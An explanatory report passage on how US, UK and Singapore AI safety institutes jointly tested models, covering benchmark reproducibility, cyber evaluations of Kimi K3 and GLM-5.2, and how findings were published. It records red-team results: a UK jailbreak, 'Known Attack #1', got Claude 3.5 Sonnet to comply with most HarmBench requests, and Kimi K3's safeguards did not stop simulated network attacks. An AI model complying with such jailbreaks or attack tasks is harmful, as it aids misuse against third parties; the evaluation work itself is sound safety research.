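- MMMLU, which tests a model's abilities in 14 languages

The network's members acknowledged that the first two tests were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones, but their aim was to learn how to run a test together. Technical staff from the three institutes met every week and recorded their settings, such as the randomness of the model's answers and the limit on their length. They used two testing platforms, the British-built Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

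| | US institute | UK institute | Singapore institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, correct answers | 96.4% | 94.8% | 96.2% (89.9% before debugging) |
| SQuAD2.0, F1 score | 82.7 | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| SQuAD2.0, worked examples in the prompt | None | None | Four |
| SQuAD2.0, reasoning before the answer | Yes | No | No |
| SQuAD2.0, instructions | Prescriptive | Basic | Basic |

#### Arithmetic

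All three teams gave the model eight worked examples before each GSM8K problem and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore teams used the same eight examples, but their first results still differed by 6.5 percentage points.

To find out why, the teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to two settings. One was the limit on the length of the model's reasoning, which can cut the model off before it reaches an answer if set too low. The other was parsing, the step in which a program extracts the final answer from the model's output. A parser that expects "1200", for example, might mark a correct answer of "$1,200" wrong. After debugging, Singapore's score rose to within 0.2 points of the American one.

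The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes did not explain why. The UK team may have used different worked examples, since the network described only the other two teams as sharing a set.

#### Reading comprehension

The SQuAD2.0 scores differed more, partly because the teams deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the wording would matter. The US team spent extra time tuning its prompt to the benchmark, and its score was 9.4 points higher than the UK team's.

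The scoring method helps explain why a prompt can make such a difference. F1 combines precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) with recall (how much of the correct answer the model gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the correct answer is two words, and the model replies with six words that include both. Its recall is 100% but its precision is 33%, so its F1 score is 50%. If the text doesn't answer a question, the model scores zero unless it declines to answer. Telling the model to answer briefly, and to decline when the text has no answer, can therefore raise its score even if it understands the text no better.

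The US team added both reasoning and prescriptive instructions, so the results do not show which change mattered more. The British and Singaporean prompts were more alike. The only difference the network listed between them was Singapore's four worked examples, which may account for most of the 4.2-point gap between the two teams.

#### Languages

According to the network's overview, all three institutes tested the model on all three benchmarks, but its findings mention only a US run of MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with less written material available for training, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The US team had given it examples of reasoning in English for every language. After discussing the results, members of the network suggested working with native speakers and writing examples in each language.

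#### What the institutes proposed

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes listed many other choices that could change a score, including the version of the model, the hardware and the degree of quantization (storing the weights with less precision to save memory). The developer makes most of these choices when it hosts the model, but institutes testing an open model may each make them differently.

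The members discussed preregistering experiments and agreeing in advance on how to report negative results. The UK institute already wrote down its methods before it received a model, but a shared plan would let institutes spot differences between their methods before testing began. If the three teams had agreed on a length limit for GSM8K, for instance, they would have removed one cause of the gap.

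Identical settings can lead every tester to underestimate a model, though. If every institute had used the basic British prompt on SQuAD2.0, their scores would probably have agreed, but all would have been too low. The network's solution was to report a range of scores from prompts with different amounts of tuning. That seems better than choosing a single official prompt, because readers can see how much a result depends on the testers' effort.

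### What this means for the pre-release reports

The Singapore team had reason to question a plausible score of 89.9% on GSM8K because two other teams had scored higher on the same questions. In the pre-release tests, the US and UK institutes mostly used different tasks, so a similar fault in one institute's software could have looked like a difference between the tasks.

Comparisons between models within one institute's tests are more reliable, because the institute gave the new model and the reference models the same tasks under broadly the same conditions. They can still mislead if a parser misreads one model's style of answer, since this lowers only that model's score. The o1 snapshot had known trouble with formatting.

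The Llama results do not show how large such errors were in the pre-release reports, because the Llama tests used single questions and answers. Most of the cyber and software tests in those reports used agents, which give tuning more opportunities to affect the results.

The institutes could exchange complete logs from their Llama tests, but it is unknown whether their access agreements for other models allowed this. If not, they may also have been less free to investigate differences between their scores on those models.

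Both institutes could also have tried a few common tasks on Llama, an open model, before a new model arrived and corrected any faults that showed up. The joint reports do not describe such a check.

### Later tests of open models

The network held two more exercises, but the published lists of participants do not include the United States. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second, which tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The third, in July 2025, covered agents and included the UK, according to AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

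By 2026, the US and UK institutes were also testing the same open models separately. In July, both published results for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's cyber abilities level with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The UK institute found the same on its own set of short cyber tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it found GLM-5.2 closer to the older Opus 4.5.

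The US institute downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers. It chose a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to users. It reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup for mistakes. This is a useful substitute for a check by a second institute, but it works only where the developer has published scores.

The two institutes' estimates for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, appear further apart, but they cover different sets of subjects and so do not amount to a disagreement about the model. CAISI (2026) judged that it was about eight months behind the best American models, giving equal weight to five subjects, including mathematics and the natural sciences. AISI's estimate covered only cyber. On short cyber tasks, AISI matched DeepSeek V4 Pro to a model released five months earlier.

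### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The company said the model had 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, which made it one of the largest open-weight models ever, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The US and UK institutes published a joint assessment of the model's cyber abilities a week later.

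#### How the institutes obtained the model

Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 27 July, four days after the assessment came out. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that the weights were released after the assessment. The institutes therefore probably used a hosted version, as any customer could, but they did not disclose whose computers it ran on or whether Moonshot had helped. They said they ran a limited selection of tests because of the model's "hosting setup", but did not explain further.

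If the model ran on Moonshot's computers, the institutes again faced the problem that the developer could log their tests, and as far as is known, Moonshot had promised them nothing. The US institute had run the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models itself instead of using the developers' services. The UK institute had planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as the other open models once its weights were released. In late October, AISI's list of publications still showed only the joint assessment.

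#### The findings

The first test, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The model is given 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and must build the most powerful attack it can from each. It earns partial credit for each stage it reaches. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

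The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a 32-step attack. The UK institute estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Vulnerabilities taken to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 |
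| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The 76% is from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), which noted that the institutes had not named the American models. Kimi K3 did not fully exploit any of the vulnerabilities, and its 32% came entirely from partial credit.

Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, so, given its average, the other nine must have ended at about step 15 on average. The best American models had completed the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems if someone told it to and gave it initial access. They cautioned that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these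 tasks.

The institutes also placed Kimi K3 on a scale of overall cyber ability. The method, which the US institute had used before, assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the chance of success as 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. This allows comparison between models that have taken different tests. Kimi K3's position came from ExploitBench alone, so the institutes gave it a wider margin of error. That margin does not indicate how the model would have done in other areas of cyber work.

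#### Who ran what

UK AISI and CAISI called the work a "joint evaluation" and did not say which institute ran each test. CAISI probably ran ExploitBench, since it had used that test on GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier and is credited on the charts of the Kimi K3 results. UK AISI probably ran The Last Ones, which is its own test and which it had already used on GLM-5.2 with the same compute limit.

If that is right, the institutes divided the tests between them, much as they had in 2024, and published only one score for each test. Outsiders therefore cannot check one institute's scores against the other's, which they can do with the Llama results.

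CAISI had reported a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench in its own assessment of GLM-5.2, with a margin of 0.9 points, while the joint assessment gave 24%. The institutes did not explain the change, which could reflect a new run, different settings or a different version of the test software. The change is much smaller than the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models, but it equals about a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2, so a second set of scores would have been useful.

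The institutes may have needed nothing from Moonshot to test Kimi K3, but to measure how far it trailed American models, they needed special access from the developers of those models. They tested the American models with some safeguards switched off that are on in the public versions.

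## How findings reached the developers and the public, from November 2024

Anthropic and OpenAI received the institutes' findings before releasing their models. The findings on the upgraded Sonnet became public 28 days after its release, and those on o1 became public 13 days after its release.

### What the developers received

US AISI and UK AISI called the feedback they gave each developer their "initial findings". They did not say when they shared it or describe it, so it could have been anything from a table of scores to a full draft. The date matters because a company that learns of a new jailbreak three weeks before a launch may have time to adjust its filters, but the night before, it can only postpone or go ahead.

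The UK AI Safety Institute offered developers its feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy", under the evaluation approach it published in February 2024. Developers could not treat good results as a guarantee, and presumably had no claim against the institute if a faulty test led them to delay a launch.

The UK institute also had to decide how much detail to disclose. A developer can fix a weakness more easily if it sees the exact prompts that exposed it, but the institute wanted to reuse its tests. In October 2024, the institute said it still needed to work out the right level of detail with the companies. It was also still deciding how to tell a developer about findings that might bear on national security.

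It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic and OpenAI received the British biology findings in full. When the institutes described the feedback, they did not say that biology was left out, but they did not specifically mention it either.

Both companies disclosed the government tests in the documents they published with the models, as TIME noted, but left out the results. For four weeks, Anthropic could cite a test by two governments, while no official source had told its customers that both governments had got past the model's safeguards. The terms of the companies' agreements with the US institute are not public and may have prevented them from publishing the findings.

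### How the institutes wrote the reports

The cover of each report lists the two institutes where a scientific paper would name its authors. The section on each risk domain opens with a joint introduction that explains why the subject matters and lists the main findings, each from one institute or the other. The US and UK institutes then describe their methods, results and possible future work in separate parts.

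MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks and called the testing "parallel". "Parallel" also describes how the institutes wrote up their results. In the safeguards section of the Sonnet report, both teams used a jailbreak that the UK institute had developed, but the UK team called it "Known Attack #1" and the US team called it "Attack 1B". The two naming systems are unrelated, according to a footnote.

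This method let each institute publish its results without vouching for the other's. The drawback was that neither had to explain why their results differed. For example, o1 beat every earlier model in US AISI's cyber tests but not in UK AISI's, and the institutes listed the two results one after the other without comment.

The o1 report came out in less than half the time the Sonnet report took, probably because the institutes reused much of the Sonnet text. They promised a comparison with "three similar reference models", as in the Sonnet report, but listed four. They also wrote that protective measures "will be implemented" in the public version of o1, although that version had been out for 13 days.

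So staff had probably written some of the report before 5 December. They may have spent the remaining time checking it, getting official clearance or waiting for a convenient date. The Sonnet report appeared the day before the International Network's first meeting, which may be a coincidence.

### The summaries

Each institute also posted a summary for general readers. According to NIST, the UK institute cross-posted the American summary on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Longterm Wiki's *November 2024 joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet* preserves the opening of the British version, which is almost identical but names the UK institute first and links to a separate British copy of the full report.

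NIST revised its o1 summary in February 2025 and its Sonnet summary in March 2025. Each page gives the revision date but doesn't list the changes.

The full reports sometimes give two different figures for the same result, and the summaries do not consistently take theirs from the same part of the report. The Sonnet summary gives the best reference model's score on the American machine-learning tasks as 48%, which matches the report's main findings but not the 46.2% in its detailed results. The o1 summary instead takes the model's apprentice-level cyber score from the detailed British section, though NIST may have corrected it in February 2025. Neither discrepancy changes a conclusion, but they suggest that nobody compared the finished documents line by line.

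In the o1 summary, NIST went further than in the introduction to the full report, writing that o1 was largely "on par with the reference models tested", apart from its extra ability in cryptography challenges. This is hard to reconcile with the British software engineering results on the same page, where o1 finished 17 percentage points behind the best reference model. The snapshot's trouble with tools may explain that gap, but people who read only the overall judgement would not know the gap existed.

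### The disclaimers

NIST's two summaries also leave out the most important disclaimer, the warning not to take the results as a sign that a model is safe to release, though both call the findings preliminary.

The institutes gave no verdict on release partly because a test score is not an estimate of risk. The danger from a model that is good at hacking also depends on who can use it, what other tools they have and how closely the developer monitors them. In the Sonnet report, the institutes said that many safeguards against misuse lie outside the AI system and that they had not assessed those safeguards.

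They called the findings preliminary because they had tested a few subjects, at one moment, with methods that were still changing.

In another disclaimer, the institutes wrote that naming a commercial product did not mean NIST or the British department endorsed it, and that their comparisons between models were only an aid to research. This was a sensible precaution for a standards agency, since a company might otherwise advertise a high score as government approval.

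In the safeguards part, the institutes also declined to decide which requests a model should refuse, because developers have different rules on acceptable use and some of the relevant responsibilities differ between the United States and the United Kingdom. They tested only whether they could get the model to answer requests it would normally refuse, so the two governments did not have to agree on a common standard.

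Outsiders drew firmer conclusions. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a commentary from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, found "significant shortcomings" in both biology and safeguards. Both institutes had got past the safeguards, which supports that part of the finding, but the evidence on biology is weaker because the public results came from multiple-choice questions about ordinary research.

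*Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, a Raconteur article for business readers about the UK institute's tests in general, kept its claims closer to what such tests can support. It warned companies that safety is "not guaranteed, even when using the most trusted suppliers".

### Why the British biology findings stayed private

The joint reports do not explain why the UK institute decided not to publish its biology findings "at this time". According to TIME, the institute usually cites security and intellectual property when it withholds results.

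The UK AI Safety Institute had already announced in February 2024 that it would publish "a select portion" of its results and restrict proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. It still says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because its work is sensitive.

Security is a more likely reason than intellectual property for holding back biology findings. Both institutes were testing the same companies' models, so a need to protect Anthropic's or OpenAI's intellectual property should have affected the American results as well. The US institute had less to withhold because its questions came from a public benchmark.

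The British tests may have been harder to describe without revealing something useful to an attacker. Even a score alone could help an attacker choose which model to use.

Still, the UK institute could have added a sentence on whether its findings broadly agreed with the American ones. The American results on Sonnet were mostly reassuring, and without that sentence readers cannot tell whether the more sensitive tests would have changed that assessment.

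Because the report attributed findings to each institute separately, it could at least include the American results. If the institutes had needed to agree on a single set of biology findings, the stricter publication policy would have applied to both.

The words "at this time" allowed for later publication, and some information followed. On 18 December 2025, exactly a year after the o1 report, the British government published the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), which lists help with biology and chemistry among the subjects covered by two years of testing. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* was the institute's first public analysis of trends across its tests. Trends across many models are useful background but cannot replace separate findings on Sonnet and o1.

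### Who approved the text

In their accounts of the testing process, the institutes wrote that staff "prepared a report on their findings". They did not say who approved it for publication, or whether Anthropic or OpenAI had seen the text first or could ask for cuts.

The UK institute usually approved its draft reports before a model arrived, with feedback from its research directors and outside advisers, according to the AI Security Institute. This early approval settled what a report would cover and what kinds of claim it could make. Somebody still had to clear the findings, but the institute did not describe that step.

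It would be normal for a developer to check a report for trade secrets, since the UK institute had promised to protect proprietary information and the developer can best recognise it. A right to remove unwelcome findings would be far more serious, because it would undermine the institutes' independence.

The published text suggests that the companies had no such right or made little use of it. NIST reported that the UK institute could "routinely" get past the safeguards it tested on Sonnet. The o1 report includes tests in which o1 did worse than both a competitor's model and OpenAI's earlier o1-preview. But this is weak evidence, since readers cannot see what a company may have had removed.

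### Whether a late report can make a difference

A report published after a model's release comes too late to inform the decision to release it, and too late for customers who adopt the model in its first weeks. If the report omits a sensitive subject such as biology, even readers who wait for it get only part of the evidence.

In January 2025, TIME made a related criticism, writing that the UK institute had not yet proved it could use its tests to make AI systems safer, and often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings. The public also could not see the full extent of the problems the institute found.

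The best argument for private feedback is that the developer decides on the release and had the findings in time for that decision. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons* gives the example of a company that strengthened its safeguards after hearing about a specific attack. Private feedback can also include working jailbreaks, which would be dangerous to publish.

The 2024 tests offer little support for this reply. When the institutes described the feedback, they did not mention any change that Anthropic or OpenAI made as a result. The companies may have made changes without announcing them.

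The history of Known Attack #1 gives some reason for doubt. The UK institute had developed this jailbreak against the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a publicly known strategy. According to US AISI and UK AISI, it got the older model to comply with 98.7% of the HarmBench requests on a single attempt. The institute then tried it on the upgraded model without adapting it:

| Version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Complied on a single attempt | Complied at least once in five attempts |
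| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2024 | 98.7% | Not given in the text |
| Upgraded, October 2024 | 77.8% | 97.8% |

The upgraded model resisted the attack a little better, but a persistent user could still get an answer to nearly every request. The UK institute already knew about the weakness before the autumn test, but it is unknown whether it had told Anthropic by then and given the company a chance to fix it.

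The record from 2025 is better. OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws that the US institute had found in ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards. These changes came from long collaborations on safeguards rather than a short test just before a launch. The public learned about them from the companies in September 2025.

Private feedback works best for flaws that have a quick technical fix, and is less useful when the concern is what the model can do. A company cannot easily remove a model's hacking skill, so it has to add safeguards, restrict who can use the model or hold back its release. The institutes did not judge any of those choices in 2024, and a company that ignored their findings would have faced no public questions until the report came out.

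The institutes could have combined the two approaches by publishing a page of main results on the day of each release, with a note of anything the developer had changed. This seems feasible, since staff had apparently written part of the o1 report before the model came out. But testing was voluntary, and a company that expected bad publicity on launch day might have stopped sharing its models.

### How the institutes publish in 2026

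The UK institute still publishes findings on named models, sometimes faster than in 2024, as with Anthropic's Mythos. In spring 2026, it also published results from its cyber tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it called one of the strongest models it had tested. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the US institute to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. The original report cited several people familiar with the matter.

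Miller (2026), in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, attributed the order to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and wrote that testing would continue but the results would stay inside the government. The article is weaker evidence because it appeared on an investment site and does not identify its source. But the attribution is plausible, because Cairncross's office later made the request to hold new models back from the UK institute.

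Some American publication continued after the reported order, since the assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July. Both are Chinese models, so the order may have applied only to leading American models. That would also explain why the institutes did not name the American models in the Kimi K3 comparison, though they may have had another reason.

By November, the US institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

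The White House has also kept its voluntary testing framework private. In September, after a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, the administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project. The Office of the National Cyber Director later sent a letter declining to produce key documents about the framework despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

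In the 2024 biology tests, the US institute published its findings and the UK institute did not. Those roles have since in effect reversed. If both institutes now test the same American model, the UK institute may publish the kind of findings that the US government keeps private, which could cause friction between the two governments.
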